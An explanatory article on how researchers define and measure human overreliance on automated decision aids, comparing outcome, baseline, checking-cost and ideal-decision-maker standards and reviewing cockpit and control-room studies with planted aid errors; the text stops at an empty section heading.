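# How to Measure Human Overreliance on Automated Decision Aids

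## What overreliance is and what a study must record

A decision aid is a system that alerts a person to something or recommends a decision, while the person still decides. Cockpit warning systems, software that checks prescriptions and chatbots that answer medical questions can all be decision aids. Overreliance means relying on an aid when, by some stated standard, the person should not have. Underreliance means not relying on it when, by the same standard, the person should have. Both matter because someone who follows every recommendation takes on all of the aid's mistakes, and someone who ignores every recommendation gets no benefit from the aid.

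A radiologist might diagnose cancer from scans with the help of software that gives its own verdict on each one. Suppose that on one scan the software finds nothing, the radiologist reports nothing, and the patient turns out to have a tumour. This outcome alone doesn't show whether she relied too much on the software. She may have barely glanced at the image because the software had cleared it, or she may have searched all of it and missed a tumour she would have missed without the software. The software contributed to the miss only if she would otherwise have found the tumour.

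### Reliance and trust

Reliance is the observable act of using an aid's output in a decision, whereas trust is an attitude. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, whose definitions many later researchers adopted, describes trust as the expectation that another person or a machine will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. The review draws on a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become actions only as far as circumstances allow. A radiologist who trusts her software may still leave it off on a busy morning because starting it takes too long.

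People also rely on things they do not trust. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who distrusts COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, after a bad experience with it. The judge may still base a sentence on its prediction, for lack of an alternative or to shift some of the responsibility. A questionnaire about attitudes is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system explained only about 18% of the variation in how far they followed its advice.

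### Misuse, disuse and the errors that follow

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, writing about automation in general, called the two failures misuse and disuse, and both terms are still used. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is neglect or underuse of it. They traced disuse mostly to false alarms. Lee and See give an example of misuse from the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators at some paper mills who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

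Automation bias is using an aid's output instead of searching for information and weighing it oneself. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than a stated standard requires. The radiologist shows automation bias if she treats the software's verdict as a reason not to examine the scan. She shows complacency if hospital rules tell her to inspect every tenth scan that the software clears and she inspects every fiftieth. In practice, usage is looser. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automation, which makes it a synonym for overreliance. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define it similarly in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy brief from a Georgetown University research centre. The narrower sense is useful because a person can also follow wrong advice after a careful search, and telling that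 person to check more would not help.

An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not point it out, and a commission error is following wrong advice from the aid. A radiologist makes an omission error if she misses a tumour because the software did not mark it, and a commission error if she orders a biopsy because the software marked healthy tissue. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with 120 medical students in which an omission error was failing to detect a prescribing mistake and a commission error was accepting a false alert. It is difficult to show that the aid caused an omission error, because people also overlook prescribing mistakes without any software. The experimenters therefore also had students prescribe with no aid, to see how many mistakes they missed then.

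This vocabulary developed in research on machines that carry out a task or sound an alarm, and much of the early research was on pilots and their cockpit automation. Medical researchers took up the subject as software began to warn clinicians about drugs and help them with diagnoses, and by 2011 there were enough studies for Goddard and colleagues to write a systematic review centred on healthcare. Researchers who study AI advice then borrowed the judge-advisor system from the psychology of advice-taking. In this set-up, a person gives an answer, hears from an adviser and answers again. Using a program as the adviser gave researchers a record of what the person thought before the advice came, which simulator studies seldom provide. Researchers now also study chatbots, which run on large language models and reply to free text with free text. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out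 in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that these replies can be partly right or a matter of opinion, and that people also ask for advice on relationships and careers, where no answer key exists.

### Three facts about each case

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the aid's advice. It can be high even when nobody relies on the aid. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans without seeing a program's answers for them, each gets 90 right, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be right on about 81 scans and both wrong on about one, so they will agree on about 82.

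In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) object to scoring people only by how often their final answers match the aid's correct or incorrect advice. Such a score does not separate a person who recognised good advice from one who already held the same view. The researchers also see an ethical difference between someone who gives up a right answer to follow wrong advice and someone who could not have solved the case alone.

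A full record of a case therefore includes three facts: whether the aid was right, what the person would have decided without it, and what the person finally decided. If researchers code the two decisions as right or wrong too, there are eight possible combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, lists all eight and the labels different researchers give them. The table gives two of these labelling schemes.

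| Person alone | Aid | Final decision | Label if any acceptance of wrong output counts | Label used by Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | None |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | None |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct reliance on the aid |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Overreliance |
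| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | None |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | None |

Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, work through an example of a clinician reading scans. Their invented numbers show why it helps to know her unaided decisions as well as her aided ones. Scaled to 1,000 patients, the example includes 200 with cancer. The clinician finds 160 of these cancers with the software and would have found 145 without it, a net gain of 15. With the software, she finds 25 cancers that she would have missed alone, but misses 10 that she would have found. She misses another 30 either way. Someone who knows only the aided results sees 40 missed cancers and cannot tell which 10 to attribute to the software.

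Their figures also leave out what the software recommended on each scan, so they don't show why the clinician missed those 10 cancers. She may have accepted a wrong all-clear. Or she may have grown tired of false alarms and dismissed a correct alert, on a tumour she would have reported if she had found it herself. That would be underreliance, though the result for the patient would be the same.

Coding answers only as right or wrong also loses information when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose a patient has cancer, and the clinician first suspects pneumonia but switches to a blood clot because the aid suggests it. She has relied on wrong advice, but her first answer, the aid's advice and her final answer are all coded as wrong, just as they would be if she and the aid had both said pneumonia from the start. It is safer to record the answers themselves.

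### What each kind of study observes

No study observes a person's aided and unaided decisions on the same case under the same conditions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) expresses this in statistical notation for judges who do or do not receive a computed recommendation. D(1) is the decision a judge would make on a case with the recommendation, and D(0) is the decision the judge would make without it. The judge makes only one of these decisions. If researchers randomly assign cases to the two conditions, they can compare the averages to learn the recommendation's overall effect. In Lehner and Yeo's example, this would recover the 160 and the 145 but not the 25 and the 10.

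Researchers who plant an error in an aid's output, as in many simulator studies, know that the aid was wrong and see the person's final decision. They don't see what that person would have done without the aid, so they infer it from people who do the same task unaided, or they assume that a competent person would have caught the error. Clinical experiments that show the doctor the scan and the advice together also don't record what the doctor would have decided from the scan alone.

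Retesting the same doctor cannot show what she would have seen without the software because, as Lehner and Yeo point out, she cannot forget a tumour it helped her find and read the scan afresh. Asking her is little better, since experts tend to overrate their own accuracy and a missed tumour looks obvious to anyone who knows where it is. Lehner and Yeo cite a pre-AI malpractice suit over a cancer that a radiologist had missed. The defence argued that only someone who already knew the location could have read the image correctly, but the plaintiff won more than $800,000.

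A two-stage design comes closest to a full record. People decide alone, then see the advice and decide again. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this design. The first answer only approximates the unaided decision, because a person who expects advice may try less hard or stop before catching a mistake she would otherwise have caught.

Records of everyday use show, at best, what the aid produced and what the person did next. Researchers then have to work out whether the output was right and estimate what would have happened without it. Sometimes nobody can find out whether the output was right. In Lehner and Yeo's example, if a parole board keeps someone in prison, nobody learns whether that person would have committed another crime. A chatbot's reply can also be hard to classify as right or wrong, because it may contain a dozen statements of which ten are correct.

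### Competing definitions

The unaided decision is the hardest of the three facts to get, and researchers disagree about whether overreliance depends on it. *Overreliance on AI*, Passi and Vorvoreanu's 2022 literature review for Microsoft, uses a broad definition, in which a person overrelies by accepting wrong output. A narrower definition also requires that the person could have done better alone. Schemmer and colleagues count only cases in which someone starts with the right answer and switches to the aid's wrong one.

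*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations slip deliberate mistakes into the AI tools their staff use. It also takes the narrow view of overreliance, which it defines as following advice on a problem that the person would solve more effectively alone. Effectiveness can include speed as well as accuracy. When speed matters, a quick answer with a small flaw may be better than the one the person would have reached slowly, and accepting it is then not overreliance.

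The choice of definition makes a large difference to the count. If the software had wrongly cleared all 40 cancers that Lehner and Yeo's clinician misses when using it, there would be 40 cases of overreliance under the broad definition and 10 under the narrow one.

The argument for the broad definition is based on the person's role. Passi and Vorvoreanu note that policymakers want human oversight, with users as the last line of defence against AI failures. A doctor who signs off a wrong diagnosis has failed in that role whether or not she could have made the right one. The narrow definition is suited to measuring whether the aid made decisions worse, because it leaves out mistakes that would have happened anyway. Its weakness is in cases where the person and the aid independently make the same mistake. Schemmer and colleagues reasonably exclude these cases because nobody can tell whether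 the person relied on the aid or on herself. But the software's agreement may stop a doubtful radiologist from taking a second look, and a study that uses the narrow definition will miss that harm.

Researchers use the term "over-reliance" inconsistently. Two of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review use a scheme that sorts cases by whether the aid's influence was good or bad for the decision. Under this scheme, a person who starts out wrong and switches to the aid's correct answer shows "beneficial over-reliance", which most other researchers would call appropriate reliance.

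Other proposals change what the definition includes. Ibrahim and colleagues include inappropriate delegation, which means handing a language model a decision that the person should have kept. This could be a fault even when the output is correct. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues that outcomes alone do not separate people who weighed a reply before accepting it from people who accepted it blindly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance only as the probability that a person follows the recommendation. They treat the ability to tell cases apart separately, so that a study can measure how much loss comes from the wrong level of reliance and how much from failing to tell cases apart. These proposals do not settle how much reliance is too much, and *Neither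 Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a standard acceptance rate.

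## Choosing the standard for too much reliance

Suppose an accountant uses software that assigns invoices to budget categories. She accepts 100 of its suggestions without reading them, and five turn out to be wrong. Whether she relied on the software too much depends on what she should have done instead. Working alone, she might have misfiled eight. Checking every invoice might have taken her longer than dealing with the five mistakes. Or the five might all have been invoices in foreign currencies, which she knew the software handled badly.

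Following wrong advice is therefore not by itself proof of overreliance. Researchers use four different standards, which require different data.

| Standard | The accountant relied too much if | What researchers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | she accepted a suggestion that was wrong | The right answer, the suggestion and her final decision on each invoice |
| Unaided baseline | she did worse with the software than she would have done without it | The right answers, her final decisions, and how people do on comparable invoices without the software |
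| Checking | she checked less often than she should have | What she checked, how often the software errs, and what checks and missed errors cost |
| Ideal decision-maker | she followed the software more often than someone who made the best use of the same information | The right answers, her own unaided answers, the suggestions, her final decisions and the information she had, over many invoices |

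### Grading the outcome

Under the outcome standard, the accountant overrelied five times. This standard is easy to apply because researchers don't need a theory of how she should have worked. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with help from AI systems, uses Schemmer and colleagues' narrow version of it. Wrong advice misled the teams in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was correct, and they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt correct advice. The study treats 0% as the ideal for both rates but acknowledges that only very discerning users could reach it.

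Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and make two objections to it. First, nobody can know whether they relied appropriately until the result is in. A patient who goes to the best doctor in the world and has bad luck did not choose badly. Second, identical decisions can get opposite grades. Suppose a bank's software recommends lending to two applicants with identical details, and one repays while the other defaults. By this standard, a loan officer who approved both relied appropriately once and inappropriately once.

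They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person relies appropriately if she accepts advice when the AI is expected to do better than she would and rejects it otherwise. In their example, a person has been right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure of an answer and follows the AI, she has acted sensibly even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

*AI, Take the Wheel* reports that when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer of their own more than 10% of the time. Outcome grading counts each of these switches as overreliance. But switching was sensible if the systems were usually right when they agreed.

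Outcome grading can also score people's reliance too highly. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, sorting images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let them tell when to accept its answers. With the AI, Avery is right 82% of the time and Blake 55%. Both get near-perfect scores for reliance, because outcome grading counts rejecting wrong advice as appropriate even when the person then makes a different mistake.

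The outcome standard still suits a hospital that wants to count how many wrong recommendations its doctors accept. But the count is misleading as evidence that the doctors were careless. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, lists verifying output in proportion to the task and the tool among lawyers' duties. Yet it proposes to measure appropriate reliance by how often lawyers accept correct output and catch incorrect output. By this measure, a lawyer who checked no citations would have nothing counted against her if they all happened to be genuine.

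### Comparing with the unaided baseline

If the accountant would have misfiled eight invoices alone, she did better with the software, so under the baseline standard she did not overrely on it. This standard suits an employer or regulator who wants to know whether introducing an aid did harm. Researchers can apply it by randomly assigning people to work with or without the aid, and they don't need to classify each piece of advice as right or wrong.

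However, if an aid is good enough, almost any behaviour passes this standard. Fok and Weld describe a group of studies in which people did better with AI advice and explanations than they did alone, but never better than the AI by itself. The AI was much more accurate than the people, so the explanations may just have persuaded them to accept whatever it recommended. Raees and Papangelis regard accepting everything an accurate system suggests as mere compliance rather than appropriate reliance. An average can also hide harm in particular cases, such as the cancers that Lehner and Yeo's clinician missed only when she used the software.

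A stricter standard compares the team with whichever does better alone, the person or the aid. Many researchers hope for teams that beat both, which they call complementary performance. But a team can fall short of the aid because the person followed it too little. Suppose an aid is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a person accepts all ten wrong answers but rejects five right ones. She gets 85 right. The outcome standard counts ten cases of overreliance and five of underreliance, yet she would have got 90 right by accepting everything. Guo and colleagues point to the same contradiction in published research, where teams do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little, while an analysis of the same results attributes most of the lost performance to people accepting wrong advice.

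### What a check is worth

The accountant could also check a suggestion instead of simply accepting it or doing the work herself. Suppose the software errs 5% of the time, and a check takes 2 minutes and catches 90% of errors. A check catches an error 4.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.90). If an error takes 30 minutes to fix later, a check saves 0.045 × 30 = 1.35 minutes on average, which is less than it takes. If an error takes 10 hours to fix, perhaps because it ends up in a tax return, a check saves 0.045 × 600 = 27 minutes on average.

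Over 100 invoices with 30-minute errors, accepting everything costs 150 minutes. Checking everything costs 200 minutes, plus an average of 15 for errors that the checks miss. With 10-hour errors, accepting everything costs 3,000 minutes and checking everything costs 500. The accountant's behaviour and her five mistakes are the same in both situations, but only in the second did she check too little. In general, a check is worth making if

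p × d × L > c

where p is the aid's error rate, d is the share of errors that a check catches, L is the cost of an error that gets through, and c is the cost of a check. With the accountant's figures, checking pays once an error costs more than about 44 minutes.

The effort counted for a check should include the work that follows from it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a simulation in which users solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked or verify it. The effort of verifying includes the effort of correcting any wrong answer the user detects. If the accountant needs 20 minutes to correct an invoice after catching an error, the average time per check rises from 2 minutes to 2.9.

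The person's beliefs about the aid also matter. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides rationally whether to hand a task to an AI system and whether to check the result. Such a worker may overrely if she overestimates how often the AI succeeds. With 10-hour errors, the accountant should check if the software errs more than about 0.37% of the time. If the true rate is above that but she thinks it is 0.2%, skipping the checks is sensible given what she believes, and telling her the true rate would help more than telling her to be careful.

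Workers in this model can delegate too much even when they know the true rate. That could easily happen in an office where the accountant saves the two minutes and a colleague loses the ten hours. A study that uses a checking standard therefore has to state whose gains and losses it counts. It also has to quantify the harm from errors, which is much harder when the error is a missed tumour.

An average error rate can hide which cases need checking. Suppose that all five of the accountant's errors were among 20 invoices in foreign currencies. Checking only those 20 would take 40 minutes and leave half an error on average. Even if each remaining error led to only 30 minutes of lost time, the total would be 55 minutes, compared with 150 for checking nothing and 215 for checking everything. If she knew about the problem with foreign currencies, she should have checked only those invoices.

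### Complacency and the optimal rate of looking

People who monitor machinery have a similar problem, except that each look at one display takes time away from the others. Early researchers inferred complacency mainly from the number of automation failures that people missed. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected that even someone who divides her attention optimally among several displays will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. Missed failures therefore don't show complacency. Researchers may infer it only if a person looks at a display less often than is optimal. Moray later called monitoring at the optimal rate "eutectic" and monitoring above it "sceptical".

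Moray and Inagaki also warned that to call behaviour complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance).

Their argument is sound, but researchers can only use it if they can work out the optimal rate. One candidate comes from the sampling theorem in signal processing. To reconstruct a continuously varying signal, one must sample it at more than twice its highest frequency. If a gauge's fastest fluctuation takes ten seconds, an operator would have to read the gauge more than once every five seconds. Parasuraman and Manzey, in their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, replied that the theorem is a limited benchmark. It applies to signals whose highest frequency is known, whereas an automated system may work for hours and then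 fail without warning. It also doesn't account for the time and attention each reading takes or how much a missed failure matters.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson instead calculated an optimum from costs. They modelled a flight simulation with three equally important tasks. Participants used a joystick to keep an aircraft inside a rectangle, controlled pumps to keep two fuel tanks within limits, and watched four engine gauges. An automated system normally corrected abnormal gauge readings, and participants had ten seconds to notice when it failed to.

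The cost of each task is the share of it that goes wrong, such as the percentage of automation failures that the person misses or the percentage of time that the aircraft spends outside the rectangle. It falls from 1 if she never looks at the display to 0 if she looks every second. To estimate the curve in between, Bagheri and Jamieson had people look at a display at a pace set by a metronome. They then looked for the strategy that minimised the total cost

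C₁(x) + C₂(y) + C₃(z), with x + y + z ≤ 1

where x, y and z are the number of looks per second at the gauges, the aircraft and the fuel. The limit of 1 reflects the assumption that a person looks at one display at a time for about a second. The best strategy was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the aircraft every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. It was almost the same whether the automation corrected 87.5% of malfunctions or only 56.25%.

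Bagheri and Jamieson compared this strategy with eye-tracking records from 24 people who had each spent two hours on the simulation. Participants whose automation was always highly reliable detected the smallest share of failures and looked at the gauges less than the other groups. Their monitoring was also significantly worse than the optimum. But by the eighth of twelve ten-minute blocks, they were monitoring about as efficiently as the other groups and moving towards the optimum. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which is supposed to develop with long exposure to reliable automation. The group's detection scores stayed low, so those scores alone would not have shown the improvement.

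This is good evidence against that account of how complacency develops, but it doesn't show that the group looked often enough in the earlier blocks. The optimum also depends on a debatable choice to base the penalty on the share of failures missed rather than the number. Missing both failures in a block with reliable automation therefore carries the same penalty as missing all seven in a block with unreliable automation, which is why reliability hardly affects the result. If the penalty were based on the number missed, people with reliable automation would have had less reason to watch the gauges, just as the accountant would have less reason to check software that rarely errs.

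Bagheri and Jamieson present their optimum as a reference point, not a target, because participants had to look away from the screen to use the keyboard. The model also assumes that people look at regular intervals, and the curves for the aircraft and fuel tasks come from only five and three operators, respectively. When a known set of readings is enough to confirm an aid's diagnosis, researchers can avoid such calculations by requiring people to consult all of those readings, as Bahner and colleagues did in a simulated control task.

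### Comparing with an ideal decision-maker

Strategy grading also has a gap, because whether one expects the AI to do better than the person depends on what one knows. Fok and Weld consider several possibilities. The expectation could be based only on past performance, in which case the person goes with whichever of the two has the better record. It could also account for the details of the case. Experienced photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snowy landscapes because they know it tends to go wrong there. Or it could account for the recommendation itself, so that someone whose aid rarely raises false alarms accepts its alarms but checks its all-clears carefully.

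Some researchers doubt that an aid's explanation adds much unless it lets the person verify the answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes this view, arguing that it ignores correlations between explanations, predictions and the features of a case. According to the paper, an explanation can be useful evidence about whether the advice is right even when it doesn't prove it.

Guo and colleagues turned strategy grading into a calculation. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI when its recommendation differs from her own:

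γ = Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H)

Here a is her final decision, y_AI is the AI's recommendation and y_H is the answer she would give without it. Like Schemmer and colleagues, they leave out cases in which the two agree. They then compare four average scores:

- R∅ is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is higher.
- R is the score of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case and both recommendations, knows how likely each is to be right, and picks the better one every time.
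- Rᵐ is the best score that the ideal decision-maker could get if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- B is the real person's score.

The difference Δ = R − R∅ is the most that anyone could gain by choosing between the recommendations case by case. The framework then splits the person's shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

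Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a radiologist and her software disagree on 100 scans, and exactly one of them is right each time. The software is right on 48 of the 60 ordinary scans but only 12 of the 40 scans of patients with metal implants. Always following the software gives 60 right answers, and always following the radiologist gives 40, so R∅ is 60. The ideal decision-maker follows the software on ordinary scans and the radiologist on the others, which gives 48 + 28 = 76 right answers, so Δ is 76 − 60 = 16.

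Now suppose the radiologist follows the software on 80 of the 100 scans and ignores whether there are implants. On average she gets 56 right. If the ideal decision-maker had to follow the software 80 times, she would follow it on all the ordinary scans and 20 of the others, and get 68 right. The reliance loss is (76 − 68) / 16 = 0.5, and the discrimination loss is (68 − 56) / 16 = 0.75. They add up to more than 1 because the radiologist does worse than she would by always following the software.

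The ideal decision-maker follows the software 60% of the time. If the radiologist cut her rate to 60% while still ignoring the implants, her reliance loss would disappear, but she would get only 52 scans right. As long as she can't tell the two kinds of scan apart, her best policy is to follow the software every time, which this framework counts as over-reliance. So if someone follows an aid more often than the ideal decision-maker would, that alone is not enough reason to tell them to follow it less.

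Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People followed it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

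Measuring losses in points scored has an advantage over comparing reliance levels alone, because it counts reliance as a loss only when it affects the score. If the person and the aid are equally good on every case, how often she follows it makes no difference, and the framework shows no loss. But the fractions are hard to interpret when Δ is small, because dividing by a small number makes even a modest shortfall look large. In Lai and Tan's experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, Δ was small because the AI was so much better than the participants that an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by ever overruling it.

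The hardest quantity to estimate is R. When every case is different, as with written reviews, researchers can't observe how often the AI is right across identical cases, so Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, they treat the collected data as if it were the full population of cases. If every case is unique, the ideal decision-maker then in effect knows the answers, and some of the discrimination loss is loss that no real person could have avoided, which is the same problem that outcome grading has. For the lower bound, they group similar cases together. Their main results use the upper bound, but they report that their conclusions also held when they grouped the cases.

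The framework also assumes that the person ends up with either her own answer or the AI's, so it does not suit numerical estimates, where people often settle somewhere in between. Nor can it score advice on questions that have no right answer.

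## Planting errors in cockpit and control-room studies

Much of the early evidence on overreliance comes from simulator experiments with planted errors. Researchers script the problems in a simulator, so they know the right answers in advance. They can also make an aid fail when they choose, which would be unsafe in a real cockpit.

In the basic design, the aid handles most events correctly but errs on a few that the researchers chose, either staying silent when something needs attention or recommending the wrong action. Participants can always discover these errors because the gauges, maps and other instruments stay accurate. A control group meets the same events with no aid.

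Without accurate instruments, following the aid might be the best anyone could do. The control group shows how many events people miss without the aid.

The visibility of a planted failure greatly affects how often people miss it. *Lessons lost*, a review of research on how people detect failures, describes a 1968 study in which Vreuls and colleagues made autopilots fail during simulated final approaches. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures when the autopilot went dead, but only 5 of 216 when it made the aircraft drift slowly. Researchers therefore can't apply a miss rate from one experiment to another without checking how visible the failures were in each.

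### A simulated flight with twelve planted errors

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each "flew" eight trials of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced when the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered the red zone, and told them what to do.

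The aid gave the right prompt for 88 of the 100 events, stayed silent on six, and gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted on the other six. Students with the aid knew that it could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always accurate, so they had no good reason to side with the aid when they disagreed. When the aid stayed silent, Skitka counted the event as missed only if the student pressed nothing, since even pressing the wrong button showed that the student had noticed something.

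| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid announced properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Misses among the six events that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, out of six | 3.92 | No comparison |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The unaided group almost never missed the six unannounced events, so these were easy to see. The aid accounts for about 2.26 of the 2.44 misses in the aided group. At one point the report gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six is 59% accuracy. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the published account, also gives 59%.

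The students relied on the aid for much of their monitoring, even though they thought it missed more events than it did. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

Skitka concluded that automation bias is unique to settings with automated aids. The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, because it compared an automated aid with no aid. A human assistant who called out 94% of events might have made the students just as inattentive.

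The students with the aid still did better overall. They averaged about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid announced properly, about two fewer on the events it missed, and about four fewer on the events where it gave a wrong directive, for a net gain of about five. So these students did not overrely on the aid by the baseline standard, although each of them overrelied several times by the outcome standard.

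The net gain depends on how many errors the researchers chose to plant. Each proper announcement increased the number of correct responses by about 0.13, and each planted error reduced it by about 0.5. If students had behaved the same way regardless of how often the aid failed, its benefit would have disappeared at an error rate of about 20%, compared with the 12% in the experiment. An experiment like this can show what people do when an aid fails, but its total score applies to a real aid only if that aid fails about as often and in the same ways.

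### Finding a baseline for wrong advice

The table has no unaided figure for wrong directives because someone who receives no directives cannot follow a wrong one. Skitka therefore used the 3.92 only to describe how often aided students made commission errors. The two groups' total scores imply that unaided students got full marks on the same six events, but the report does not list their score on those events separately.

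Researchers can get around this by counting how often unaided people make a mistake on the same problem, whatever the cause. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch did so in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), using a simulated control room in which 56 engineering students supervised a space capsule's life-support system. When something broke, a student had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the right repair.

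Three groups of 14 students had an aid that diagnosed the fault. The aid gave the first group only the diagnosis, also listed the actions to take for the second, and carried out those actions for the third once the student agreed. A fourth group of 14 had no aid. The researchers told the aided students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

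The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 aided students, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading needed to detect the error. In the unaided group, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault's difficulty can explain only a small part of the aided students' errors. On the faults that the aid diagnosed correctly, aided students were right almost every time, while the unaided group was right about 91% of the time.

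This kind of baseline suits problems that people can solve on their own, such as diagnosing a fault. It is less useful for false alarms. Unaided people seldom act on a problem that isn't there, so the baseline will usually be close to zero.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, used an unaided group to test whether bad advice is worse than none. Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, and each calls for a different response. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that identified the kind of icing, and nine had a command display that also told them what to do.

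Accurate information from either display helped pilots deal with the ice. When the information was inaccurate, pilots with a display did worse than those with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the display. Performance fell most with the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable.

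Pilots given inaccurate information did worse than the unaided group, which shows that the wrong display harmed their performance. Without an unaided group, the researchers would have seen only that pilots did better with accurate information than with inaccurate information. That could happen even if a wrong display did no harm, because pilots might ignore it and use their own judgement.

### Professional pilots and two-person crews

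Students at a desktop computer have little training and nothing at stake, but Mosier and colleagues (1998) found the same kind of errors among professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots missed 55% of the automation failures that came without a warning. After a false automated warning of an engine fire, every pilot shut down the engine, although the other engine instruments showed nothing wrong. Afterwards, 67% recalled signs of fire that had not been present.

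The study had no unaided group, so we don't know how many of the unannounced failures these pilots would have caught without the automation. Shutting down the engine may also have been sensible even for a pilot who doubted the fire warning, because a twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, while a real fire can destroy the aircraft.

The false memories are harder to explain this way. A pilot who had read the other instruments and acted out of caution should have remembered that they looked normal. But the researchers asked about the evidence after the event, and a pilot who has just shut down an engine may fill in details that justify the shutdown. The recollections don't establish what the pilots believed when they made the decision.

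A NASA simulation found that automation bias persisted in pairs of pilots, the normal crew of an airliner. It had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it could not show whether a second person helps catch errors. Skitka therefore ran a second experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in 48 pairs. They used the same simulated flight as before, cut to four trials, again with six silent failures and six wrong directives. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

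Pairs made about as many errors as solo crews. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. But the number of misses varied so much from crew to crew that even if pairs truly missed half an event fewer than solo crews, the difference would probably not have reached statistical significance.

The same experiment tested ways of preventing the errors. Some crews learned in training that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and others learned that they had to. A third group had the same requirement and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all crews saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

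Neither the prompt nor the plain order to check made a significant difference. Crews who were taught about the errors, which was the fullest training, still followed an average of 2.59 wrong directives, or 43% of the total. The average was 3.31 for crews who were only ordered to check and 3.84 for those who knew they could check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported that the training did not reduce omission errors.

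One possible reason is that a directive gives people a cue to check. A crew that remembers its training can look at the gauge whenever it gets a directive to press a button. Without a directive, the crew has no cue and must watch the instruments constantly.

### Watching automation that seldom changes

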